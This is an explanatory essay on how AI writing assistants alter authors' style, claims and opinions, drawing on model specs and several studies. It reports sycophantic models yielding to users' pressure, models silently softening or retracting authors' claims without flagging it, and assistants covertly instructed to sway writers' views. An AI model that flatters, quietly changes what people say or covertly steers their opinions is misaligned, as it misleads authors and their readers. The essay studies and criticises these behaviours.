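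Asking the author matters most when an assistant is drafting. It makes least sense for suggestions offered mid-sentence, where a question would interrupt the writer. If an assistant works from the notes "Roof bad, no costing, don't vote to close yet" and opens the letter with visitor numbers, it has added an argument. The argument may be good, but the author needs to know that the assistant added it before signing the letter.

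### Where the comparison with an editor breaks down

An author or publisher chooses an editor, often based on the editor's earlier work. Many people get their assistant with their email program or from their employer, with standing instructions written by a developer they have never met. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, ranks a developer's instructions above a user's (OpenAI, 2025). Editors who work for a publishing house also answer to someone other than the author. But unlike Carver, an author using an assistant can reject its changes without risking a friendship or a book contract.

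An editor also remembers the project, or at least keeps a style sheet. An assistant may have lost part of a long session, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still access. An editor who had lost half the correspondence would tell the author, but an assistant can carry on without mentioning the loss. It would help if the assistant listed the author's ground rules with each long revision. The campaigner could then see at once that "leave my 'till' alone" was missing from the list.

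An editor may spend weeks on a book, while an assistant can rewrite a chapter in a minute or two. The author's reading then becomes the slowest part of the job, which is a good reason to make fewer changes. But an assistant can also produce alternatives easily. Where an editor would ask whether "Not this year, anyway" should stay, an assistant can show the paragraph with and without it. Choosing still takes the author's time, as answering queries did for Einsohn, so an assistant should offer alternatives only for changes that affect the meaning.

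The difference in scale between a human editor and an AI assistant matters most. OpenAI's systems serve hundreds of millions of people. Suppose an editor wrongly turns an opinion into a statement of fact in one of every hundred texts. An editor who revises 200 texts a year would harm two authors, while a model with the same error rate that revises ten million texts a day would make the mistake 100,000 times a day. Editors also have different bad habits, which partly cancel out across everything people publish, whereas a single model's errors push all the texts it revises in the same direction.

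Few authors could detect such a habit, because 99 in 100 would have nothing to complain about. The developer has to look for it across many texts, and can correct it for everyone in one update, which no editors' association can do for its members. Both points support holding assistants to a stricter standard than human editors on unrequested changes of meaning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

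OpenAI has asked its models for restraint since it introduced the Model Spec in May 2024. The default behaviours it listed then included being helpful "without overstepping", asking clarifying questions when necessary and not trying to change anyone's mind.

A revision in September 2025 came closer to an editor's level of edit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says an assistant should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, like a consultant with a "Scope of Work". It should also prefer reversible steps, minimize disruption and disclose anything irreversible. OpenAI wrote these rules for models that take actions such as sending emails, but they also suit editing. If an author asks for a shorter second paragraph and the assistant also rewrites the fourth, the change to the fourth is a side effect.

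Under the October 2025 version, models should respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. A writer who says "clean up my introduction" faces a similar but smaller risk. To reduce such risks, OpenAI says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask where appropriate.

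The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document has been reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and to use good judgement where those instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI has also removed much of its detailed guidance on style.

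*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, after mentioning a pregnancy in a different conversation. The message should not reveal the pregnancy. A ghostwriter would use the same discretion, treating what a client says in an interview as background until the client agrees to publish it.

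Attention to context should also help an assistant preserve an author's voice. An assistant that has seen the campaigner's earlier letters has good reason to leave "till" alone. But the same attention could lead it to overreach. It might correctly infer that the campaigner wants to win the council vote, decide that councillors respond better to formal letters, and write "As a patron of the Mill Road library" again. Knowing a letter's purpose helps an assistant carry out a request, but the author still decides how to achieve that purpose.

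In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the new version of the spec with the previous one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The older rules on scope and clarifying questions are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

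Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. In the announcement, it said it wants models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", though it keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. It accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw.

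Editing calls for both judgement and fixed rules. An assistant needs judgement to apply Editors Canada's advice on affirmative constructions without making authors sound surer than they are. But it should follow a fixed rule to preserve every number and "not" in a grammar edit, because anyone can check whether they have survived and authors gain nothing from leaving them to the assistant's discretion.

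These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI conceded in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### Preserve, improve or follow instructions only

An assistant needs a policy for the sentences an author didn't mention. It could preserve them, improve them wherever it thinks it can, or try to do only what the instruction states.

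The best argument for preserving an author's voice and intent is that wrongly changing a sentence is worse than wrongly leaving it alone. The author can see a clumsy sentence that the assistant left in and ask again, but may never notice that it replaced a carefully chosen one, and readers will hold the author to the new wording. The argument is stronger when many people use the same assistant, because a preserved text at least keeps whatever made it different from everyone else's.

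However, many people don't know what to ask for. A first-time grant applicant may not realise that reviewers look for the project's aims on the first page. If an assistant corrects the spelling without mentioning the missing aims, it preserves the applicant's text, but the applicant may lose the grant as a result.

The case for improving text by default is that people who ask for help with their writing usually want it to be better, and so do their readers. Professionals have long had editors to fix their weak openings, and an assistant can offer something similar to people who could never afford an editor. Writers also often prefer the rewritten text. Lish's versions of Carver's stories, which some critics preferred to the originals, are about the best example in support of this position.

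But an assistant can't improve a text without some standard of good writing, and if the author hasn't supplied one, it will use whatever its training rewarded. Lish applied his unusual taste to a few writers, while a popular model may apply a single taste to eulogies and parking appeals alike, for millions of people who never chose it. And even if Lish did improve the stories, Carver had begged him to stop the book's publication.

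An assistant that only follows instructions has the advantage of leaving taste to the author. OpenAI argued in its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI was defending how it ranks instructions, but the same reasoning applies to prose. A developer whose models overruled authors on style would be setting taste for a large share of what people write. Literal obedience is also predictable, so authors can learn what each request will do.

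Most instructions, though, are too vague for this to work. "Make this flow better" doesn't settle whether "Roof's bad, I know" should stay. The assistant still has to decide whether to preserve or improve each sentence the instruction leaves open, so this position doesn't avoid the choice between the other two.

A sensible policy would follow the instruction when it is clear, preserve the text when it isn't, and suggest further improvements in a separate note. The grant applicant would get back a corrected application with the comment, "Reviewers usually look for the aims on the first page, and yours are on page three. Shall I move them?" These notes give the author more to read, and someone dashing off an email to a letting agent might prefer the assistant to fix everything without comment. They should be able to say so once and have the assistant remember.

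### Hard cases

A nurse applying for a job writes in her second language, "I am working on this ward since three years and never I received a complain." She asks the assistant to make her sound like a native speaker. A large change of voice is faithful because she requested it. The assistant might write, "I have worked on this ward for three years and have never received a complaint." It should not write, "In three years on this ward I have built an unblemished record of patient care." Her employer can confirm that she received no complaints, but "unblemished" also implies that she made no mistakes, which she never claimed.

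She may also find that difference harder to notice than a native speaker would, so a list of marked changes may not protect her. A short explanation in her first language would help more. An assistant shouldn't assume that every second-language writer wants what she wants. Someone who asks only for corrected grammar may be happy with the rhythm of their English, and a foreign-sounding rhythm is not a grammatical error.

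An author's aims may change during the work. Suppose the council publishes a repair estimate of £900,000, and the campaigner decides that the library should move to the old bank instead. The first letter no longer shows what the campaigner wants, but it is still the best guide to their voice. OpenAI's October 2025 rules suit this case well. A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if they conflict, and when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. The assistant should therefore argue for the move while still following the campaigner's rule about "till".

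A change in the author's position is harder to handle when nobody announces it. The assistant may have drafted a sentence accepting the library's closure "if suitable premises can be found", and the campaigner may have left it in while reading quickly. Suggestions can shift what writers think, so the sentence might now reflect the campaigner's view, or the campaigner might not have noticed it. OpenAI gives a model's own earlier messages no authority over what it does next, and an assistant could apply the same principle to the author's position. If it can't find the new position in anything the author wrote, it should ask: "Your first letter opposed the closure. This one accepts it if the library can move. Is that what you want?"

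Someone may ask for a voice that isn't their own, such as a charity's house style or the chairwoman's voice for a speech she will give. The assistant then needs samples of that voice, because the author's earlier writing doesn't show how the text should sound. The ghostwriter's duties apply in full, including giving the named person a real chance to reject the draft. An employee who requests the speech can't approve it on the chairwoman's behalf unless she has agreed to that.

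Following a user's request faithfully does not justify passing off text as the work of someone who knows nothing about it. For example, a job applicant might upload emails from a former manager and ask for a reference in the manager's voice. Readers would wrongly take it as the manager's word, and a good imitation would make the deception worse. A clearly labelled parody of the manager for a leaving party would not deceive anyone.

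Suppose a campaigner writes that the council "has refused to publish the repair costs", but notes pasted into the same session include a council email promising the figures in June. If the assistant silently changed the wording to "has not yet published", it would alter the campaigner's claim without permission, but if it polished the sentence without comment, it would help to mislead readers. An editor would query the claim: "Your notes say the council promised the figures in June, so it may dispute 'refused'. Should I change this to 'has not yet published'?"

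The author may have an answer, perhaps that the council has since withdrawn the promise. An assistant can easily be wrong about a local dispute or last week's news, so it should express doubt about a claim rather than call it false. If the author admits that the claim is false but still wants it, the assistant should decline to strengthen it, as an editor could. A letter to a newspaper may still be one-sided. The campaigner does not have to make the council's case, and an assistant that adds it "for balance" changes the letter's stance.

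### Whether fidelity is just flattery

Critics could object that an assistant that protects people's words and opinions is only telling them what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that covers agreeing with users, praising them and giving way when they push back. OpenAI has opposed it in the Model Spec since at least February 2025, writing that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything" (quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy*, 2026).

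But fidelity differs from flattery because it concerns what an assistant does to a text rather than what it tells the author. An assistant could leave every word of the library letter alone and still warn the campaigner that it won't persuade anyone. It could also call the letter wonderful and then rewrite it from start to finish.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) shows that accuracy and approval can vary separately. The study used four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. A "soft-sycophantic" version affirmed the user first and raised doubts gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" version never contradicted the user. The baseline had no instructions about its manner.

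In the writing part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned 198 people to one of the four versions. Each person wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote the first drafts alone, then got at least two rounds of feedback. All four versions were instructed to give feedback and never rewrite the email, so the writers made every revision themselves. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being shown which version had given the feedback.

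| Version | Average gain in score | Average words added |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Baseline | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 0.24 | 8.8 |

The emails improved slightly in every group. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts and for the task, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in final quality among the groups (p = 0.959). The objective version led people to add more words than the soft-sycophantic one, but the extra writing didn't detectably raise their scores.

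This result is weaker than it may look. Based on the 95% confidence intervals, each of the other versions could differ from the baseline by up to about 0.2 points, two-thirds of the average gain of 0.3. The emails were short and fairly easy, and no group revised without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. A quality score also can't show whether an email still sounded like its writer or made the complaint they intended.

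The study's design is a better answer to the objection than its scores are, because the writers had the same control over their text whether the assistant criticised or praised it. An assistant can therefore be fully candid and still leave the revising to the author.

The researchers' tests of the models themselves give better reasons to want candour. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer to a factual question. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%. If a campaigner insisted that the council had "refused" to publish its costs, the hard-sycophantic version would probably offer little resistance, and the baseline might not offer enough.

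Another test compared feedback on a piece of work with and without a comment from the user. When the user said they really liked the piece, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 65.2% for the objective version. When the user said "I wrote" the piece, the figures were lower, at 79.5% and 64.4%. Authors are therefore more likely to get an honest opinion from an ordinary assistant if they don't reveal how they feel about the draft or that they wrote it.

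But people may not enjoy candour. In a separate study, 200 people discussed contested policies with the same four versions. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one, and trusted the objective version less than the baseline. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the manner, because their instructions changed both. They told the objective version to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise, which is blunter than most editors would be with a client. They didn't test the gentler disagreement of a good query.

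## How a single AI revision changes style and meaning

An assistant can change a text heavily in one revision, even when the author asks for only modest edits. The style usually becomes more formal and less personal, and this shift is much the same across models from different companies. Changes in meaning depend more on the request and are easier to miss.

### What happens to style

Van Nuenen took 300 first-person stories from an existing collection. Some came from Reddit and Facebook, some were transcripts of oral histories from a road trip, and others were short written recollections. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, producing 2,700 rewrites. Each time, the model was given a different instruction: to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", or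 simply to rewrite it.

Told to improve the stories, all three models pushed all 13 markers in the same direction. These are the average changes for ten of them:

| Marker | Change | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the 50 commonest words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Vocabulary richness, based on words used only once | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
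| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

An 8.4% fall in function words counts as a large effect because people differ so little in how often they use these words. The rise in dashes looks enormous mainly because the original writers used so few. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

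One young writer ended an account of a breakup with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 changed this to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The facts are the same, but few people that upset would write "cannot". In another story, the chief actuary of a health insurer talked about working out what costs "are gonna be" next year. Gemini, told only to rewrite, turned this into a task that "requires accurately forecasting healthcare costs".

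Averaging the 13 effect sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, gives one figure for how strongly each model changed the style:

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt made little difference, so the models weren't just responding to a hint that the story needed polish. The choice of model mattered more than the wording. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without any instruction about voice than the other two models did when told to preserve it.

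Van Nuenen chose markers that earlier research had linked to style, so the agreement among models might be weaker on a different list. The study also had no human editors revise the same stories. A good copyeditor would have added some of those commas too, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the change is specific to AI.

### Whether authors become more alike

If AI changes many people's texts in the same direction, the texts may start to resemble each other, which researchers call homogenisation. Van Nuenen tested for this by measuring the style of each rewrite made under the "improve" instruction and finding the closest match among all 300 originals. A rewrite that kept its author's style should match its own original. GPT-5.4's rewrites matched their own originals 14.3% of the time, Claude's 1.7% and Gemini's 1.0%, compared with 0.3% for picking at random.

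This test shows how much individual style a revision can erase, but it doesn't prove that the stories became more alike. If every story became more formal by the same amount, the rewrites would differ from each other as much as the originals did, but many would now be closest to a more formal original by someone else. The spread of the rewrites is better evidence. Claude's rewrites were 9% less spread out than the originals, and the reduction was smaller for the other two models. So the stories did converge, but much less than the matching figures suggest.

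Other researchers have also found convergence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers at a computing conference, summarises several experiments. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more alike. Sourati and colleagues examined 880,000 texts and found that the core content stayed the same while the style became more uniform.

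### Why asking for voice only partly works

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice cut the average effect by 32%, to 0.76, still close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. The instruction roughly halved the rise in emotion words and word length, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%.

Van Nuenen's tentative explanation is that such a prompt restrains what a model adds better than what it removes. The study didn't test why, but there is a plausible reason. A model can easily leave out a flourish. To keep an author's function words, it has to keep the author's sentences, and the same instruction tells it to improve them. Told to keep the library campaigner's voice, an assistant might return this:

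> Roof's bad, sure. But there's still no repair estimate, and without one it's hard to justify a vote to shut it.

The campaigner had written, "Roof's bad, I know. But the council hasn't told us what it'd cost to fix, and till it does I can't see how anyone can vote to shut it." The new version is still chatty and uses contractions about as often, but it drops "till" and all three first-person pronouns. It also leaves out the council, which removes any blame for the missing estimate.

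The pattern has exceptions. The models tend to remove contractions, but with the voice-preserving prompt the average loss fell almost to zero, and GPT-5.4 and Claude added a few. Perhaps contractions are such an obvious sign of informality that they are the first thing a model preserves when told to keep a voice. Vocabulary variety, which the models increase, still rose by 35% with that prompt.

The instruction also made Claude's rewrites more alike, though they changed the originals less on average. Their spread fell by 16% with the instruction, compared with 9% without it. In one story, the narrator noticed that a stranger online had changed their name to "disgusting trash" and messaged them to ask if they were okay, explaining, "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy, including strangers." Claude lost the narrator's voice by giving them a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see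 people doing okay and adding, "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." Neither of the other models showed such a marked increase in similarity, so this may be specific to one version of Claude.

### What happens to meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

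They asked for five kinds of edit:

- a general revision
- a "minimal" edit
- a revision for grammar
- a completion, in which the model saw only the first paragraph and wrote the rest
- an expansion with more detail and depth

The students' own revisions moved their essays in many directions in the embedding space. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, into a region that no student's essay had occupied. The students typically changed their mix of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech by less than 5%. When making general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%.

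The label "minimal" is misleading because the instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the essay's length but not how much of it the model may change. The large changes under this label therefore don't show that models ignore requests for light edits.

The grammar edits are a fairer test, but some were made with the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims, evidence and reasoning. A model told to fix grammar while reading those comments had conflicting instructions. Measured with one of Google's embedding models, grammar edits shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, but by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with them. Measured with the smaller MiniLM model, grammar edits without comments shifted the essays by about 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the "minimal" rewrites. A small shift doesn't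 guarantee that the meaning survived, but a plain request to correct grammar clearly carries much less risk than the paper's main finding suggests.

One student was firmly against self-driving cars. The essay's ending, in paraphrase, fared as follows:

| Version | How the essay ends |
|---|---|
| Student's first draft | The cars will hinder society more than they help it. They are dangerous and too expensive, and the effort should go into ordinary cars and driver education. |
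| Student's own revision | The same, word for word. |
| GPT-5 mini, "minimal" edit | The cars involve serious trade-offs, with real benefits for some people as well as new risks and huge costs. Improving ordinary cars would be wiser than rushing to replace them. |
| GPT-5 mini, grammar edit | The cars will probably hinder more than they help in the near term. Ordinary cars and driver education should come first, while careful testing continues. |

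The grammar edit sounds closer to the original than the "minimal" one, but its phrase "in the near term" concedes much of the argument, and it adds a call for more testing that the student never made. It also adds a sentence about hackers causing collisions. The student's revision contains a similar addition, so the expert had probably asked for it. That request would justify the sentence about hackers, but not the softer ending.

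Another student began with a friend's car accident, weighed both sides and ended up wary of self-driving cars. In revision, the student opposed them and added that they would destroy jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft supported "the continued development and careful integration" of the technology, though its narrator still wouldn't buy one. Both revisions made an ambivalent essay more decisive, but in opposite directions. An editor would have asked the student which position to take, because the draft alone didn't make that clear.

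Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 were light users, who estimated that AI generated less than 40% of their text, and 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o labelled each essay's stance, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI.

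This was mostly drafting, not revision. One heavy user asked the model to reach a conclusion and then to supply "a one-line closer", and got a sentence about happiness as a "holistic journey". The result is also weaker evidence than it seems that heavy use made the essays neutral, because the researchers randomly decided who could use the model but the participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays without it. The light users' essays resembled those written without AI, which fits either explanation.

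### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Van Nuenen used the same embedding model as Abdulhai and colleagues but drew the opposite conclusion about meaning, largely because the two studies compared the rewrites with different things. Van Nuenen's benchmark was pairs of unrelated stories, so any rewrite that stayed on the subject would look faithful. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students who often left whole paragraphs untouched, so almost any thorough rewrite would look drastic.

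The requests differed too. Van Nuenen explicitly told the model to preserve the meaning in one of three instructions. Most of the students' drafts came with an expert's comments on how to improve the argument, which a model can hardly act on without changing what the essay says.

The effect of a revision probably also depends on the kind of text. A story about a breakup consists mainly of events, and revising the prose doesn't require changing them. An essay on self-driving cars takes a stance, which changing a word or two can weaken. The standard arguments on both sides are also familiar, so a model can easily add ones the author left out.

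But even van Nuenen's stories changed somewhat in content. The rewrites contained fewer words such as "because" and "therefore" (d = −0.47) and more phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize" (d = +0.49). Removing a "because" may remove the author's reason, and adding "I now realize" gives the narrator an insight they may never have had. Asking the AI to preserve the author's voice reduced the loss of causal words by only 17%.

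Altered claims are also hard to notice once the text around them has been reworded. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested this on 80 short passages, planting one change in each, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some streams" to "all streams". Four models judged whether the altered passage still meant the same as the original. In one version, the planted change was the only difference. In another, a model had reworded the rest of the passage but left the altered sentence untouched.

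The rewording made the judges 23 to 60 percentage points more likely to approve the change, depending on the model. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rejected a change from "often" to "always" when that was the only edit, but approved the same change in a reworded passage, describing the shift as "minor". A short checklist of things to compare cut the wrongful approvals by 24 to 76 points, so the judges were capable of detecting the problem.

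The rewording may also have introduced other changes. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible shift in meaning beyond the planted one in 20 of them. The instruction had been to keep every fact and qualification, so these extra shifts are informative even though they make the experiment slightly harder to interpret.

People also find it hard to tell whether a revision has changed the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models polished scientific claims under instructions to preserve the meaning. The people who checked the results agreed that few claims had changed in meaning but disagreed about which ones.

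These studies suggest that a rewrite usually keeps the subject and most of the facts. It is most likely to distort how sure the author is, the reasons the author gives, and which side a balanced argument ends up favoring. Abdulhai and colleagues' examples show that these distortions can happen, but not how often.

### What newer models do to claims

The models in both studies are now out of date. The best test of their successors is Liao, Huang and colleagues' *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which covers 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 pre-ChatGPT computer science papers, listed each paragraph's claims, and had a model check whether each rewrite kept, strengthened, softened, retracted or dropped them.

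The wording of the request made a great difference. When the researchers asked six of the models only to polish a paragraph, the models added no more unsupported caveats than the authors had included. They softened 3 to 11% of the paragraphs' 482 claims, or between one claim every five paragraphs and two every three. When asked for a paragraph that would withstand peer review or answer a reviewer's likely concerns, the models softened 14 to 33%. Asking for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, also produced many more caveats than asking for polish.

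Models from different companies softened and retracted claims at different rates. In the main test, which asked for paragraphs that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. The share softened had risen over successive GPT models, from 15% with GPT-4o.

Caution can be warranted, because researchers do overstate their results. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers, concentrating on claims the model seemed to have retracted. They agreed that it had changed 48 of them, and both judged 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They disagreed about the rest. One paper had concluded that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified the science more than others did, and its readability scores confirmed this. The model instead wrote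 that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", a change both students judged unnecessary.

GPT-6 Astra had seen only one paragraph, so it couldn't have known about those scores. Its doubt was reasonable, and a good way to raise it would have been to ask, "Do you have evidence elsewhere in the paper for this comparison?" Instead, it changed the text without flagging the change, which made the authors deny something they had shown.

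These results are encouraging for people who want only light polishing, at least of academic prose. But they cover only one field, and the models used to track the claims often gave conflicting answers about which ones GPT-6 Astra had retracted. Liao and colleagues measured claims and caveats but not contractions or pronouns, so their study can't show whether the newest models flatten an author's voice less than van Nuenen's three models did.

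### Whose style gives way

If assistants pull everyone towards the same style, writers who already use that style lose very little of their voice. In van Nuenen's study, the informal Reddit posts lost more of their voice than the written recollections, which were already fairly formal. The same instruction can therefore remove much more of one author's voice than another's.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found a similar imbalance between countries. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The experiment tested suggestions rather than revisions, but it shows which group's style shifted.

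With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To find out which group's writing had changed more, the researchers compared writers who had suggestions in one country with writers who worked alone in the other. Both effects were small, but Indians with suggestions moved further towards the Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) than Americans with suggestions moved towards the Indians' (d = 0.12).

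The researchers also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country from the text. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for people who wrote alone to 83.5% for people with suggestions. On the emails, which rarely mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "India" would have been right about 55% of the time, almost as often, because 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian.

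Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this. The suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries, and the reduction among the Indian writers was not statistically significant. But their vocabulary became about as varied as the Americans'.

The essays show what kind of detail was lost. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, gifts and "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could equally describe Christmas. An essay on biryani written without suggestions specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg in the recipe and date chutney on the side, while one written with them praised its "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so the comparison can't show what each would have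 written in the other condition. The details in the more generic essays are still true, which is why an author might accept them without objection.

The study was fairly small, and GPT-4o is an old model. Its suggestions also supplied about half the text of the Indian participants' essays, compared with 42% for the Americans, so part of the imbalance may reflect how much suggested text each group accepted. An assistant revising a finished essay would at least start with details like Laxmi and the nutmeg already in the text. Indian writers would probably still lose more, since their usual way of writing is further from the model's.

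### Where the shared direction comes from

The most popular explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a model trained to please people in general, without knowing what any one of them wants, will learn to write whatever most people find convincing. That could explain why their models made essays both more emotional and more analytical, but their experiments didn't test it.

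The best evidence that training models to follow instructions contributes to a loss of variety in writing comes from an experiment by Padmakumar and He, which *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also summarises. People who wrote essays with a model trained this way, partly through human feedback, produced less varied work as a group. Other people used a version without that training, and their essays showed no significant loss of variety. However, the models were early ones, and people used them to write new essays, not to revise finished ones.

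Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. Much published writing has been edited, and a model that has learned what usually comes next may make unusual sentences more conventional. Van Nuenen found some support for this using GPT-2, a 2019 model that had no training on human preferences. The rewrites were easier for GPT-2 to predict than the originals, even though their vocabulary was more varied. But predictability increased most in the rewrites by GPT-5.4, the model that changed the 13 markers least. Becoming more predictable is therefore not quite the same as losing the author's style, and a single cause may not explain both.

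The request also strongly affects how much a model changes, as Liao and colleagues' polishing results show, but it can't be the whole explanation. Van Nuenen's models moved the style in the same direction whether the instruction was to improve the text or just to rewrite it. Neither instruction mentioned formality, so that preference must have come from the models.

Automated grading could reinforce such preferences. Liao and colleagues asked two models to act as peer reviewers and score the rewritten paragraphs out of 10. Deleting only the unsupported caveats lowered the overall score by 0.82 points on average, although the doctoral students had judged most of the caveats they checked redundant. A developer who used scores like these in training would reward caveats that readers don't need. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that has happened, and Liao and colleagues say they can't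 tell which part of training makes GPT models so defensive.

Van Nuenen calls the pull towards polished prose a structural feature of current AI rewriting. All three companies' models do seem to shift writing in that direction, but the size of the shift varies. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than half as much as Gemini did under the same instruction, so developers probably have more control over the problem than "structural" implies.

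## How suggestions change what the writer thinks

Suggestions that appear while an author is still writing can change what the author thinks. In several experiments, people wrote with assistants that researchers had deliberately made one-sided. Both their texts and the opinions they reported afterwards moved towards the assistant's position, usually without their noticing. Researchers know much less about the effects of ordinary assistants, or about how long such changes last.

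### The social media experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first large experiment of this kind in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation in grey about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or carry on typing. Before each request to GPT-3, the software added a hidden instruction to the writer's text. For half of these writers, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

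Then 500 independent judges labelled the position taken in each of the 9,223 sentences. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to say that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

Haste explains some of this, since people paid to do a task may accept any suggestion that helps them finish. Those who took less than 160 seconds shifted the most. But people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences, also shifted (d = 0.34, compared with 0.5 overall). Most people also did much of the writing themselves, and on average they typed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

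Later in the same session, the writers gave their own opinions in a survey. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the posts. A post and a survey answer are different measures, but the gap suggests that many people wrote something more one-sided than they believed.

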